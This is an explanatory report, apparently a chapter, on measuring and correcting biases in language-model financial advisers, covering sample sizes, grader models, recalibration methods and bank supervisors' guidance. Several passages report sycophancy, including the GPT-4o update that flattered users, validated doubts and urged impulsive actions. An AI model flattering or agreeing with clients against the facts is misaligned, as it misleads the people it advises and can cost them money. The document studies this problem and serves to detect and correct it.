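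Gao and colleagues conclude that prompting fails because the bias is in the model's parameters, so only changing them can correct it. They then remove most of the bias by fine-tuning, which shows that changing the parameters can work but not that nothing else could.

Their explanation would also rule out corrections that prompts do make. All of a model's behaviour comes from its parameters, including sycophancy and the tendency to follow a system prompt. If prompts couldn't correct a bias that was in the parameters, the accuracy prompt could not have cut Gemini's sycophancy rate from 64.4% to 7.4%. Changing the weights doesn't guarantee success either. When Petrov and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on examples of models rejecting false statements, its sycophancy rate fell only from 55.6% to 51.0%.

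A better explanation may be that models have learned good alternatives to some biased behaviours but not to others. They have learned to correct people as well as agree with them, so an instruction can make correction more common. To forecast returns without extrapolating, a model needs the relationship between last month's return and next month's, which is weak and tends slightly towards reversal. Telling it to "be rational" does not supply that relationship. A prompt that stated it, or gave the long-run average return as a starting point, might do better. This is conjecture, though, and Gao and colleagues list worked examples and step-by-step reasoning among the approaches already tried against forecasting biases.

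The prompting results for extrapolation also come from models that are two years old, and newer models may respond differently. Results for one bias are weak evidence about another, even in the same model. The structured "academic" prompt brought GPT-5.2's extreme preference for saving close to normal but had no effect on the drift in its portfolios. The models fine-tuned on harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty stayed cautious when told to be risk-loving. A deployer therefore has to test a prompt against each bias it wants to correct. If one wording fails, it is worth trying a few others before moving to a more expensive method.

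### Why "10% less cautious" is not a measurement

Suppose a model recommends that test clients put an average of 50% of their wealth in shares, and the deployer has good reason to think the average should be 55%. Adding "be 10% less cautious" to the system prompt seems like the right correction, since 55 is 10% more than 50.

But the model has no dial for caution that this sentence turns down by a tenth. The words change the probabilities of the tokens that follow, by an amount that depends on how the model has learned to respond to such phrases. The result could be 55% in shares, or 60%, or the same portfolio with fewer warnings. The only way to find out is to run the same clients through the service with and without the sentence. The results might look like this invented example:

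| Sentence added to the prompt | Average recommended share of wealth in equities |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| "Be slightly less cautious" | 56% |
| "Be 10% less cautious" | 61% |
| "Be 20% less cautious" | 60% |

Of the three added sentences, the deployer should choose "slightly less cautious", even though it is the only one without a number. The percentages in the other two are only labels for settings, and the settings are not in the expected order.

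The order of the last two could be due to chance. GPT-5.2's recommended equity share varied by about 6.5 percentage points between repeated answers to the same prompt. If every client's answer varies by that much, the difference between two 50-client averages has a standard error of 6.5 × √(2/50) = 1.3 points. That is small enough to distinguish 56% from 61%, but not 60% from 61%.

Once the deployer has measured the sentence's effect, they can use it as a correction for that model, prompt and kind of client. It may not suit another model. The same accuracy prompt cut sycophancy by 24 points in GPT-6 Astra and by 57 in Gemini 3.8 Flash, and the deployer could not have predicted either figure from the prompt's wording.

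An instruction is easier to manage when its effect is visible in the answer. If the prompt says to keep six months of spending in cash, the deployer can see whether each recommendation does so, even though six months may be wrong for a particular client. An instruction about confidence, such as "Answer only if you are at least 97.5% sure", is harder to manage. That threshold is correct for the pension transfer with a £150 check, but the instruction protects the client only if the model is calibrated at that level.

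## Measuring a deployed adviser and measuring again after changes

A deployer can find out whether a model is calibrated, too cautious or too quick to agree by comparing its answers with reference answers on a sample of real questions. The calculation is simple, but finding reliable reference answers is harder, and so is keeping the result up to date, because the model, the clients and the markets can all change the week after the test.

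### From a question to a signed error

The deployer first chooses a quantity to measure where errors cost clients money, such as the recommended share of wealth in equities, the tax due on a withdrawal, or the gap between stated confidence and accuracy. A general quality rating from 1 to 10 is unsuitable because nobody can convert it into pounds.

Each question then needs a reference answer. A realised outcome, such as the client's actual tax bill, works best if it arrives quickly and depends little on luck. Investment returns depend heavily on luck, so a few years of returns are weak evidence of whether the advice was good. Expert judgement is quicker, but experts have biases. In the King's comparison, for example, advisers recommended more risk when their own investments were risky. If two experts answer separately, before seeing the model's answer, the deployer at least learns how far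 they disagree. A normative model, such as the life-cycle model that Choukhmane and colleagues used, calculates the best decision from stated assumptions. It treats every client consistently, but if it assumes that shares will return 7% a year and they return 4%, it will count sensible caution as a mistake.

The questions should be a random sample from the service's own records. They should include whole conversations, since nearly all the sycophancy failures in the FIGS scenarios came after the first reply. Rare questions on which mistakes are expensive need heavier sampling, and the deployer then has to weight the results by each type's share of all questions. Suppose pension transfers are 5% of all questions but half of the sample, and the model gets 30% of them wrong and 10% of everything else. The error rate in the sample is 20%, but the rate across the service is 0.05 × 30% + 0.95 ×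 10% = 11%.

For each client, the signed error is the model's answer minus the reference answer. With n clients, an average error ē and a standard deviation s between clients' errors, the approximate 95% interval for the true average is

ē ± 1.96 · s / √n

If a model recommends an average of 5 percentage points less in shares than the reference across 100 clients, and s is 12 points, the interval runs from −7.4 to −2.6. The model is almost certainly too cautious on average, but adding 5 points to every recommendation could be nearly twice the correction it needs. The sign of each difference matters because an average absolute error of 5 points could also come from a model that is too cautious for half its clients and too bold for the rest.

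Asking each question several times reduces the noise. Suppose errors differ between clients with a standard deviation of 10 points, and repeated answers to the same client vary by 6.5 points, as GPT-5.2's did. With k answers for each of n clients, the standard error of the average is √((10² + 6.5²/k) / n). For 50 clients, it falls from 1.7 points with one answer each to 1.5 with five. Asking 250 clients' questions once each uses the same number of answers and lowers it to 0.75, but requires 250 reference answers instead of 50. Repeats therefore make sense when experts' time is the main expense. They also reveal inconsistent advice, which a single run can't.

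### How many cases

To estimate an error rate of about p to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, a deployer needs roughly

n = 1.96² · p(1 − p) / m²

cases. For a 20% error rate and a margin of 5 points, that is 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0025, or about 246. Halving the margin quadruples the number to 984.

These cases must be independent. Five answers to one question count as one case, and five questions from one client count as fewer than five, because a model that gets a client's pension wrong once will probably do so again. If each client contributes five questions and the correlation between errors on the same client's questions is 0.3, the deployer has to multiply the sample size by 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.3 = 2.2, and so needs about 540 questions instead of 246.

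Rare errors require a different calculation. If a human check costs £150 and a mistake costs £6,000, a service that wants to skip the check has to show that the model errs less than 2.5% of the time. If the true rate were 2.5%, the chance of seeing no errors in 119 cases would be 0.975¹¹⁹, or just under 5%. The service therefore needs to test 119 cases without an error to be 95% confident, and a single error means it has to test more.

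### Outcomes that arrive late or never

While the outcome of a pension decision is still decades away, the deployer can score results that appear early, such as tax charges, missed deadlines, transfers that clients reverse, and complaints. None of these shows whether the client will have enough money at 85, so the deployer has to use a normative model to assess that.

Outcomes are also missing whenever the client ignores the advice. Suppose the model is wrong 20% of the time, and clients follow 80% of its correct recommendations but only 40% of its wrong ones, because some of them notice the mistake. Clients then follow correct advice in 64% of all cases and wrong advice in 8%, so the deployer would calculate an error rate of 8 / 72, or 11%, from its records. That figure is accurate for the advice clients acted on, but it is too low to use for correcting the model or for predicting what will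 happen when less sceptical clients join. The same bias arises when the service sends its most doubtful cases to a human adviser and then looks only at the rest.

The remedy is to draw the test cases from all the advice the model gave, whether or not anyone acted on it. This is easier in finance than in medicine because market prices are public, so a deployer can calculate what a recommended portfolio would have earned for a client who never bought it.

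### Tests that contain the future

A backtest uses past cases, so the deployer doesn't have to wait for outcomes, but the model may already have information about what happened next. For example, a deployer might ask for advice on a client's situation from 2018 and score it against later events, but the training data of a 2026 model includes the crash of 2020. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (Kong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways such information enters a test. It can be in the model's weights, even when the events came after the developer's stated cutoff date, since models have produced specific information about events after their stated cutoffs. It can also come from a search tool. A search restricted to documents from before 2020 can still return material shaped by the 2021 attack on the US Capitol, because search engines rank pages by later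 clicks and links. Publishers also edit pages without changing the original date.

Kong and colleagues propose a Structural Validity Framework of five pass-or-fail requirements for evaluations. They wrote it for trading systems, so the last column of the table suggests equivalents for personal advice.

| Requirement | Trading system | Advisory service |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal sanitation | Use only information available on the decision date | Score forecasts only on events after the model's training data ends |
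| Dynamic universe construction | Include companies that later failed | Include funds that later closed and clients who left |
| Rationale robustness | Trace factual claims to stored sources; swap company names and scramble inputs to detect invented reasons | Swap the pension provider's name and check that the old provider's rules don't reappear |
| Epistemic calibration | Report uncertainty and accept "no trade" as a valid answer | Accept a referral to a person as a valid answer |
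| Realistic implementation constraints | Deduct trading costs, computing costs and losses from delay | Deduct fees and the cost of human checks |

In their view, a result that fails any requirement can serve as a stress test or proof of concept but cannot support a claim about performance in use. Many published results would have trouble passing. Of 164 conference papers on language models in finance from 2023 to 2025, only 26.8% mentioned the problem of future knowledge, and 1.2% mentioned survivorship bias, the error of testing only on companies that lasted. For example, if 80 of 100 funds survive a decade and return an average of 6% a year, while the 20 that close return 1%, a test on only the surviving funds shows 6%, but an investor choosing among all 100 at the start could expect 5%.

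Kong and colleagues consider the objection that historical data of this quality is expensive and would shut out smaller research groups. They answer that a group without the data should make a narrower claim. This seems right for trading profits, where a small leak of future prices can produce the whole result. For advice, the pass-or-fail rule is probably too blunt, because knowing about 2020 ruins a test of return forecasts from 2018 but barely affects a test of whether the model can apply the 2018 tax tables. The framework also lacks a direct test. Of the 112 respondents to its survey, 50 completed it, and half of those considered missing tools the biggest obstacle to dealing with bias. That shows demand for a checklist, but not that systems which pass it do better with real clients.

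A deployer can avoid the problem by recording the model's forecasts today and scoring them as events happen. This is slow for pension forecasts but quick for questions such as whether a central bank will cut rates next month.

### Opposite errors behind a good average

Even a clean test can mislead a deployer who looks only at the overall result. For example, a hypothetical model might state 80% confidence in every answer.

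| Questions | Number | Stated confidence | Correct | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pension tax | 500 | 80% | 65% | +15 points |
| Household budgeting | 500 | 80% | 95% | −15 points |
| All | 1,000 | 80% | 80% | 0 |

The expected calibration error is zero, so the model appears to need no correction. But suppose a wrong answer on pension tax costs the client £2,000 and a thorough human check costs £500. At the average error rate of 20%, the expected loss is £400, so the check looks too expensive. The true error rate for pension tax is 35%, which makes the expected loss £700. If the service relied on the average and skipped the check, it would cost its clients an expected £200 per pension tax question.

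The deployer could find this error because it knew which questions were about pensions. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, look for groups that nobody has labelled. Their target is

δ(x) = E[ Y − f(X) | X = x ]

where X is a question, f(X) is the model's confidence in its answer, and Y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A negative δ means that the model is overconfident on questions like x. One right or wrong answer says almost nothing about δ, so the method averages over similar questions, and a small neural network learns which questions to treat as similar. Training rewards the network for groupings in which the local averages are far from zero, because a grouping that mixes overconfident and underconfident cases would cancel them out. A penalty for groups that are too small keeps it from putting each question in a group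 by itself and mistaking luck for a pattern.

On artificial data with three hidden clusters, the estimated errors correlated at 0.95 with the true ones. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar then tested 12 language models on four datasets, including medical exam questions and general knowledge. In 18 of the 48 model-dataset combinations, the calibration error in the worse of the two regions (overconfident or underconfident) exceeded the overall error by at least 0.06. In those 18, the worse region contained 41% of the test questions on average. In several model families, the errors became more uneven as the models grew larger.

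The experiments used pretrained models without chat training because these produce a wider range of confidence figures. The results therefore show that averages can hide large errors in opposite directions in language models, but not how often this happens in the assistants that deployers use. The method also requires marking each answer right or wrong, which isn't always possible with advice.

Most deployers should begin with known groups, such as topic, age and size of the decision. Each group needs its own sample, so estimating a 20% error rate to within 5 points in four groups takes 984 cases in total. A deployer who examines 20 groups with 95% intervals should expect one to look biased by chance. Any finding should therefore be confirmed on new cases before the deployer corrects for it. Some effects are too small to detect this way and require matched prompts that differ in one detail,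 as in the experiment with gender labels.

### Using a model as the grader

Collecting nearly a thousand expert judgements is expensive, whereas a language model can grade the same answers for a few pounds. But the grader may share the adviser's faults, including the preference for sycophantic answers that Bharadwaj and colleagues found in commercial models.

A deployer can use the grader's speed and still end up with the experts' standard. The grader scores a large number N of answers, experts score a random subset of n, and the deployer adds the average difference between the two on that subset:

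estimated error rate = (grader's average on all N) + (average of expert score − grader's score on the n)

Prediction-powered inference uses a small sample of expert-checked answers to correct a grader's estimate of the error rate. For example, a grader marks 12% of 5,000 answers as wrong. Experts check 300 of them and find 60 wrong (20%), while the grader marked only 39 of those 300 as wrong (13%). The grader's rate on the checked answers is 7 percentage points too low, so the corrected estimate for all 5,000 is 12% + 7% = 19%.

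The uncertainty depends mainly on how often the grader and the experts disagree. Suppose the grader missed 27 of the experts' 60 errors and wrongly flagged 6 good answers. The variance of the difference is then 33/300 − 0.07² = 0.105, and the standard error of the estimate is roughly

√(0.12 × 0.88 / 5,000 + 0.105 / 300) = 1.9 percentage points

The interval is 19% plus or minus 3.8 points. The 300 expert scores alone would have given 20% plus or minus 4.5 points, and matching the narrower interval without the grader would take about 430 expert scores. The improvement is useful but modest because this grader missed almost half the errors. The deployer would do better to ignore a grader that disagreed with the experts even more often.

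The correction works only if the experts check a random subset of answers. If they check the answers that look most suspicious, the difference they find will not apply to the rest. The correction adjusts the average but leaves each grade as unreliable as before, so a deployer can't use the corrected grader to approve a particular client's answer. A grader that is lenient on tax and harsh on budgeting needs a separate correction for each. If the experts all overlook the same tax charge, the estimate will contain the same error.

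### An update that nobody downstream asked for

All these measurements describe one version of a model, which the developer can replace. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the harm, and on Monday it began a rollback to the earlier version that took about 24 hours. Around 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the rollback, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

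The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of memory, fresher data, and a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings probably made the problem worse because they sometimes favour agreeable answers. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI's account describes no experiment that removed the changes one at a time.

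Before launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and went ahead because users had responded well. A deployer who judges its own service by client satisfaction would repeat this mistake, because a sycophantic model raises satisfaction.

A firm whose staff used ChatGPT to draft advice would have had a different assistant on Friday than on Wednesday, even though the firm had changed nothing. OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle and did not announce it in advance. Any correction the firm fitted to that weekend's answers would have been wrong by Tuesday. The account concerns ChatGPT, so it is not evidence that the versions OpenAI sells to deployers changed too. Deployers can often request a fixed, dated version, which is sensible,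 but developers eventually retire these versions, and the replacement needs a full new measurement.

### Changes outside the model

New clients can raise the error rate of a model that hasn't changed. If the model is wrong for 10% of employees and 30% of self-employed clients, a service with 80% employees and 20% self-employed clients has an error rate of 14%. If a marketing campaign brings the mix to 50/50, the rate rises to 20%. A deployer who has measured each group separately can calculate the new rate without another test, provided the new self-employed clients resemble the old ones.

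A new tax year can make last year's correct answers wrong, so the deployer has to update the answer key before rerunning the test. Similarly, a forecast correction fitted in a rising market may make forecasts worse in a falling one.

Advice can also change the outcome used to score it. Suppose the service tells a client that she has a 70% chance of running out of money before she is 85, so she cuts her spending and the money lasts. Her case contributes a squared error of 0.7² = 0.49 to the Brier score, nearly twice the 0.25 from a forecast of 50%, even though the warning worked. A deployer who corrected for many such apparent errors would make the warnings weaker. It helps to record the forecast with its condition, such as "if you keep spending £3,000 a month", and to score it only for clients who kept spending that amount.

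### When to test again

A simple re-test rule needs a fixed set of about 250 questions with reference answers. The deployer reruns the set after every known change to the model, system prompt, tools or tax rules, and also once a week in case of changes that nobody announced. It then counts b, the questions that the model used to get right and now gets wrong, and c, the questions that have gone the other way, and calculates

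z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

Random variation moves answers in both directions about equally, so z stays near zero unless something has changed. If b is 28 and c is 12, z is 2.5 and the error rate has risen by 16 / 250, or 6.4 percentage points. Reusing the same questions makes the test more sensitive. With two separate samples of 250 questions, the same rise, from 20% to 26.4%, would have given a z of only 1.7.

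After a known change, a z above 2 or below −2 is a reasonable trigger for a full new measurement. This includes improvements, because a correction fitted to the old errors will overshoot. A limit of 3 is better for the weekly runs, since it would produce about one false alarm every seven years, compared with two or three a year for a limit of 2. Until the new measurement is complete, the deployer should suspend its corrections for the affected questions and have a person answer the ones where a mistake would be most serious.

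The rule will miss small changes. When about 40 answers switch, a true rise of 7 points goes undetected with a limit of 2 roughly one time in five. The deployer should also avoid using these questions when writing prompts, because a prompt tuned to them will look better than it is. It should regularly replace some of them with questions from recent clients.

### What bank supervisors expect

Bank supervisors have long expected similar checks on statistical models. The current US text is *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve issued with two other agencies on 17 April 2026 to replace its 2011 guidance. It describes validating a model before first use, comparing its outputs with real outcomes, and continuing to monitor it as products, clients and markets change. The same principles apply to models that banks buy, even if the vendor keeps the code and data secret.

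However, the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", and leaves banks to choose suitable controls under their existing risk management. It is also unenforceable, and the agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with over $30 billion in assets. A deployer's own statistical correction might count as a model under the guidance's definition, even though the underlying language model does not. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks, said in its bulletin on the guidance that the agencies planned to ask for information on banks' use of generative AI (OCC, 2026).

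On 4 November 2026 the OCC issued a framework that does cover these systems. According to the law firm Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), the OCC recognises that a single validation may not be enough when a system's answers vary, or when updates, prompts or vendors change its behaviour. The National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"* adds that the framework encourages banks to consider whether vendors must give advance notice of material changes, and lists invented fees and interest rates among the possible sources of legal liability. The OCC wrote the framework for its examiners and says that it creates no new requirements. Existing consumer-protection law still applies to whatever a bank's chatbot tells a customer.

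India's central bank has gone further, according to Business Standard's *RBI eases third-party model validation norms, sets additional AI safeguards* (2026). Its final guidance requires banks and other regulated firms to have a board-approved policy on model risk. A firm that cannot inspect a vendor's model may instead test the model's outputs against set benchmarks, backtest it, and check how stable its answers are. The firm remains accountable for the results, and for generative AI it must also provide human oversight and verify the outputs.

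## Recalibrating stated probabilities

Once a deployer knows how often a model's 60% forecasts come true, it can correct later ones with a formula, usually Platt scaling, without changing the model or the prompt. The same Platt scaling coefficient improved forecasts in one large test and made them slightly worse in another, so a deployer can't rely on a coefficient from someone else's results.

### Stretching and shifting the log-odds

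Platt scaling turns a stated probability p into a corrected probability p′:

p′ = σ(a · logit(p) + b), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The logit, or log-odds, is zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below it. The coefficient a multiplies the log-odds and b shifts them. If b is zero, a value of a above 1 moves every forecast away from 50%, and a value between 0 and 1 moves every forecast towards it.

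With a = 1.73 and b = 0, the map multiplies a forecast's log-odds by 1.73. A forecast of 0.60 has log-odds of 0.41, which become 0.70, or a probability of 0.67. In the same way, 0.85 becomes 0.95. The map is symmetric around 0.50, so 0.40 becomes 0.33 and 0.15 becomes 0.05.

To fit a and b, the deployer collects past forecasts with known outcomes and runs a logistic regression of the outcomes on the log-odds. With y = 1 for an event that happened and y = 0 for one that didn't, the software searches for the a and b that minimise

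−Σ [ y · ln p′ + (1 − y) · ln(1 − p′) ]

Suppose a model gave 100 events a 70% chance and another 100 a 40% chance, and 75 of the first group and 25 of the second happened. The best fit is a = 1.75 and b = −0.39, which maps 70% to 75% and 40% to 25%. It also maps 50% to 40%, because the model's probabilities were too high on average as well as too close to 50%.

The correction can make stated probabilities less extreme or more extreme. If a model states tax facts with 95% confidence but is right 80% of the time, it needs a = 0.47 (with b = 0). If the same model gives a 70% chance to events that happen 90% of the time, its forecasts need a = 2.59. A single map fitted to both would correct neither well, so the deployer should fit one map for confidence in answers and another for forecasts of events.

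### Temperature scaling and isotonic regression

Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a number T and adds no shift. For yes-or-no questions, it is Platt scaling with a = 1/T and b = 0, so a = 1.73 corresponds to T = 0.58. It needs less data because it fits only one number, but it can't correct a model's bias towards yes.

Temperature scaling also extends to questions with several outcomes. Suppose a model gives interest rates a 20% chance of rising, 50% of staying the same and 30% of falling. Stretching each probability separately with a = 1.73 gives 8.3%, 50% and 18.8%, which add up to only 77%. Temperature scaling raises each probability to the power 1.73 and divides by the sum of the results, which gives 12.7%, 61.8% and 25.5%.

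Isotonic regression corrects forecasts without assuming a particular curve. It sorts past forecasts by stated probability and merges neighbouring groups whenever the higher forecast came true less often than the lower one. If 100 forecasts at each of 60%, 70% and 80% came true 64, 58 and 85 times respectively, it would correct both 60% and 70% to 61%, and 80% to 85%.

This flexibility is risky with little data. If the five highest forecasts in a small sample all came true, isotonic regression would raise every later forecast that high to 100%. For this reason, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) chose Platt scaling over isotonic regression in their study of software repairs, *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision*.

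### Why averaged forecasts need stretching

People who combine human forecasts have long pushed the average away from 50%, a practice known as extremising. Suppose two analysts start from 50% and each finds a different piece of evidence that favours an event by 3 to 1. Each says 75%, so their average is also 75%. But someone who had seen both pieces would put the odds at 9 to 1, or 90%. Doubling the log-odds of the average gives the same 90%.

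If both analysts had read the same report, 75% would have been right and any stretching would have made the estimate worse. The best coefficient therefore depends on how much evidence the forecasters share, which is hard to know in advance.

Averaging probabilities directly adds to the effect. The ordinary average of 95% and 55% is 75%, while averaging their log-odds gives 83%. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) shows that extremising is a form of Platt scaling. Multiplying the average log-odds of several forecasts by d is the same as applying Platt scaling to that average with a = d and b = 0.

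### The AIA Forecaster

Alur and colleagues at AIA Labs, part of the investment firm Bridgewater, built a system that answers yes-or-no questions about future events. Ten agents running OpenAI's o3 search the news independently, and each returns a probability with its reasoning. A supervisor agent then looks for points where the ten disagree and runs more searches to settle them. The supervisor's new forecast replaces the average of the ten only if the supervisor reports high confidence in the change. The last step is Platt scaling with a = √3 (about 1.73) and b = 0.

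The main test used 498 questions from ForecastBench, a public benchmark whose questions come from prediction markets and datasets such as share prices. The table gives Brier scores, where lower is better.

| Correction | Coefficient fixed in advance | Fitted on the same benchmark | Fitted on another benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1140 | – | – |
| Platt scaling | 0.1076 | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
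| Extremised average of log-odds | 0.1085 | – | – |
| Isotonic regression | – | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |
| Linear regression | – | 0.1119 | 0.1125 |

For the middle column, the researchers fitted each question's correction on all the other questions. Platt scaling did best in every column. Fitting it on a different benchmark gave only about half the gain, and isotonic regression lost most of its gain, which is consistent with its tendency to overfit.

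It is unclear how much of the improvement from 0.1140 to 0.1076 came from Platt scaling. The first score is for the plain average of the ten forecasts, but the second is also the published score of the complete system, which includes the supervisor. The supervisor alone brought the score to 0.1125, so if the corrected forecasts had already been through it, scaling contributed 0.0049 rather than 0.0064. Averaging helped about as much, since a single forecast picked at random scored 0.1182.

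The supervisor may not be worth copying. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) found a similar step less accurate than a plain average in preliminary tests on other ForecastBench questions.

Most of the gain from scaling came from forecasts of 60–80% and 20–40%. Scaling hardly changes forecasts near 50%, and a correct forecast of 99% has almost no room to improve.

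### Whether RLHF caused the hedging

Alur and colleagues say that the models' pull towards 50% is "likely" a result of RLHF. As evidence of hedging, they quote extracts from o3's reasoning. In one, o3 was forecasting whether a swimming record that had stood for 14 years would survive another month. It estimated that the record had a better than 99% chance of surviving any given week, then cut its forecast from 98% to 97% to allow for unknowns. They also report that changing the prompt did little to stop the hedging.

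Another of the paper's examples is weaker. When asked whether an index of US corporate bonds would rise over a month, the model cited the index's rise in about 61% of past months and gave a probability of 60%. The index did rise, but one rise doesn't show that 60% was too low. If the historical rate is a fair guide, stretching the forecast to 67% would have made it worse.

Even where the hedging is real, there is little evidence that RLHF causes it. The report doesn't compare a model before and after preference training. The corrected forecasts were also averages, which can need to be moved away from 50% regardless of what produced them.

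The human results also count against the claim. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, scored 0.1110 on the same questions, based on the median forecast of about eight people per question. When Alur and colleagues applied Platt scaling to those medians, the best coefficient was 1.72, almost exactly the stretch that the system used, even though the superforecasters had no RLHF training.

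The system's own best coefficient was higher, at 2.27. The difference could reflect extra caution in the model, possibly caused by RLHF. It could also come from how much evidence the ten agents shared, or from chance, which can't be ruled out because neither coefficient has a published margin of error.

To avoid tuning the system to the benchmark, Alur and colleagues took √3 from a theoretical paper by Neyman and Roughgarden (2022) on combining experts' forecasts. That makes the test fairer, but it also means that the size of the correction isn't based on o3's observed errors.

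A better test of the RLHF claim would give one model the same questions and news articles immediately before and after preference training, take a single forecast per question from each version, and fit the coefficient a separately to each set of forecasts. If RLHF causes hedging, the later version should need the larger coefficient.

### The same correction on a newer model

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, later tried the same fixed correction on GPT-5.1, using 1,587 ForecastBench questions published between May and July 2026. The two studies share an author, Rohan Alur, and both came at least partly from AIA Labs. This time the correction made the Brier score 1.7% worse, raising it from 0.1517 to 0.1542. Yuan and colleagues did not test whether this small rise was statistically significant.

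Several things had changed since the first study:

- The model was GPT-5.1, not o3.
- The prompt told it to act as a well-calibrated forecaster and warned that the scoring would penalise overconfidence.
- The questions were newer, and the score gave equal weight to questions from prediction markets and from datasets, although there were far more of the latter.
- Each forecast came from a single run, not from ten runs and a supervisor.

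The switch to single runs could have reversed the result without any change in the model's caution. Suppose the evidence on a set of questions supports 70%, but half of the runs give 50% and half give 90%. Events forecast at 90% happen only 70% of the time, so a single run looks overconfident, and stretching 90% to 98% increases the error. The average of many runs is 70% and needs no correction. Random variation therefore lowers the best coefficient for a single run, and averaging removes much of that variation.

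Yuan and colleagues averaged ten runs of GPT-5.1, which lowered the score to 0.1417, but they did not report the effect of stretching that average by √3. If stretching had helped, single runs would be the most likely explanation for the reversal, and if it had hurt, the model, the prompt or the questions would be more likely. Without that result, the cause can't be isolated. Averaging improved the score in both studies, while stretching improved it in only one, so a deployer that can run the model several times should average the runs first and then fit its correction to the average.

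The reversal doesn't show that GPT-5.1 was overconfident, either. Raising a forecast from 60% to 67% lowers the squared error by 0.05 if the event happens and increases it by 0.09 if it doesn't. On average, the change helps only if more than 63.4% of such events happen, which is halfway between the old forecast and the new one. For a change from 85% to 95%, the threshold is 90%. If a model's 85% forecasts come true 88% of the time, the model is underconfident, but a coefficient of √3 would still make those forecasts worse by raising them to 95%.

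Stretching also made some related forecasts less consistent. If a model gives a 65% chance that rates will be cut and, asked separately, a 45% chance that they won't, the two add up to 110%. Stretching changes them to 74% and 41%, which raises the total to about 116%. In the GPT-5.1 test, the average squared error of this kind rose by 61%. A service that shows clients both figures should reconcile them before stretching either.

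### A separate offset for each kind of question

Platt scaling on the confidence figure alone can't help the earlier model that stated 80% confidence in everything but was right 65% of the time on pension tax and 95% on household budgeting, because it gives every 80% the same correction. The deployer can add an offset c for each group g:

p′ = σ(a · logit(p) + b + c_g)

With a = 1 and b = 0, an offset of −0.77 lowers a stated probability of 80% to 65% for pension tax, and an offset of +1.56 raises it to 95% for budgeting.

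Offsets fitted to small groups are unreliable. If the deployer has only ten answers about inheritance and all ten were right, the best-fitting offset is infinite and the corrected confidence is 100%. Hierarchical Platt scaling prevents this by penalising large offsets during fitting, so a group gets a large offset only if it has enough data to support one. With a penalty of c²/2, ten right answers out of ten would raise a confidence of 80% to 91%, and 100 out of 100 would raise it to 98%.

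Murphy tested this idea on ForecastBench, with a separate offset for each source of questions. He measured results with the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so higher is better. In early tests with the Kimi K2.5 model, ordinary Platt scaling raised the index by 1.48 points and the hierarchical version raised it by 1.80. When the model also had the crowd's forecast, which left less to correct, the gains were 0.72 and 0.98. A rise in the index from 70 to 71 lowers the Brier score by about 0.006, close to the gain in the AIA Forecaster.

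With Gemini 3.1 Pro, however, Murphy found no statistically clear overall gain from calibration. Offsets seem to add a small gain where Platt scaling already works, but the evidence is preliminary and the benefit again depends on the model.

Lin and colleagues form the groups automatically, with software that clusters similar cases and fits a separate Platt map to each cluster. Across 14 models that revised code, this gave lower calibration error than a single map for all cases, mostly on the task of responding to reviewers' comments. A deployer with enough cases in each cluster could try the same with clients' questions.

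### Putting the corrected number into words

After correcting a stated probability, the deployer still has to make the words around it match. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for doing this.

The method uses a list of hedging phrases, such as "probably", which three small language models rated by how confident each one made a statement sound. To correct an answer, the software estimates the model's confidence in it and uses Platt scaling to adjust that estimate based on past accuracy. It then finds the five phrases whose ratings are closest to the adjusted figure and gives them to another model as a guide for rewriting the answer. Suppose 18 of 20 sampled answers say that a withdrawal is tax-free, but past answers with that much agreement were right only 70% of the time. "Your withdrawal is tax-free" might then become "Your withdrawal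 is probably tax-free".

Yeh and colleagues tested this with five open models on three question-answering benchmarks, fitting the correction on 30% of each benchmark and testing it on the rest. Agreement among 20 sampled answers was the best source of confidence figures, and using it cut the calibration error of the wording by 45–59%. Corrections fitted on one benchmark still cut the error by 30–62% on another. They transferred better than the AIA Forecaster's correction, perhaps because the models' errors were mostly in the same direction on all three benchmarks.

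When the rewriting model received the corrected figure without the list of phrases, it preserved the content of the answers about as well, but its wording matched the figures less closely. Simply telling the original model to hedge worked even less well.

These results probably overstate how well the method works. The same three language models rated the phrases and then judged the rewritten answers, so the rewrites only had to match how those models interpret the phrases. Yeh and colleagues compared the models' ratings with human ratings, but did not test whether the new wording led anyone to a better decision. Readers also interpret "probably" differently, so an advisory service should print the percentage next to the phrase. It should check the facts again after the rewrite, because a model can omit details such as a deadline when it adds a hedge.

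### Errors that recalibration leaves in place

As long as a is positive, Platt scaling preserves the order of the answers by confidence. If the model is more confident in a wrong answer about pension transfers than in a right one about savings accounts, it will still be more confident in the wrong one. The AUROC stays the same, and a deployer that sends the 100 least certain answers to a human adviser will send the same 100. Isotonic regression can't reverse the order either, although it can create ties. Offsets can change the order between groups but not within them.

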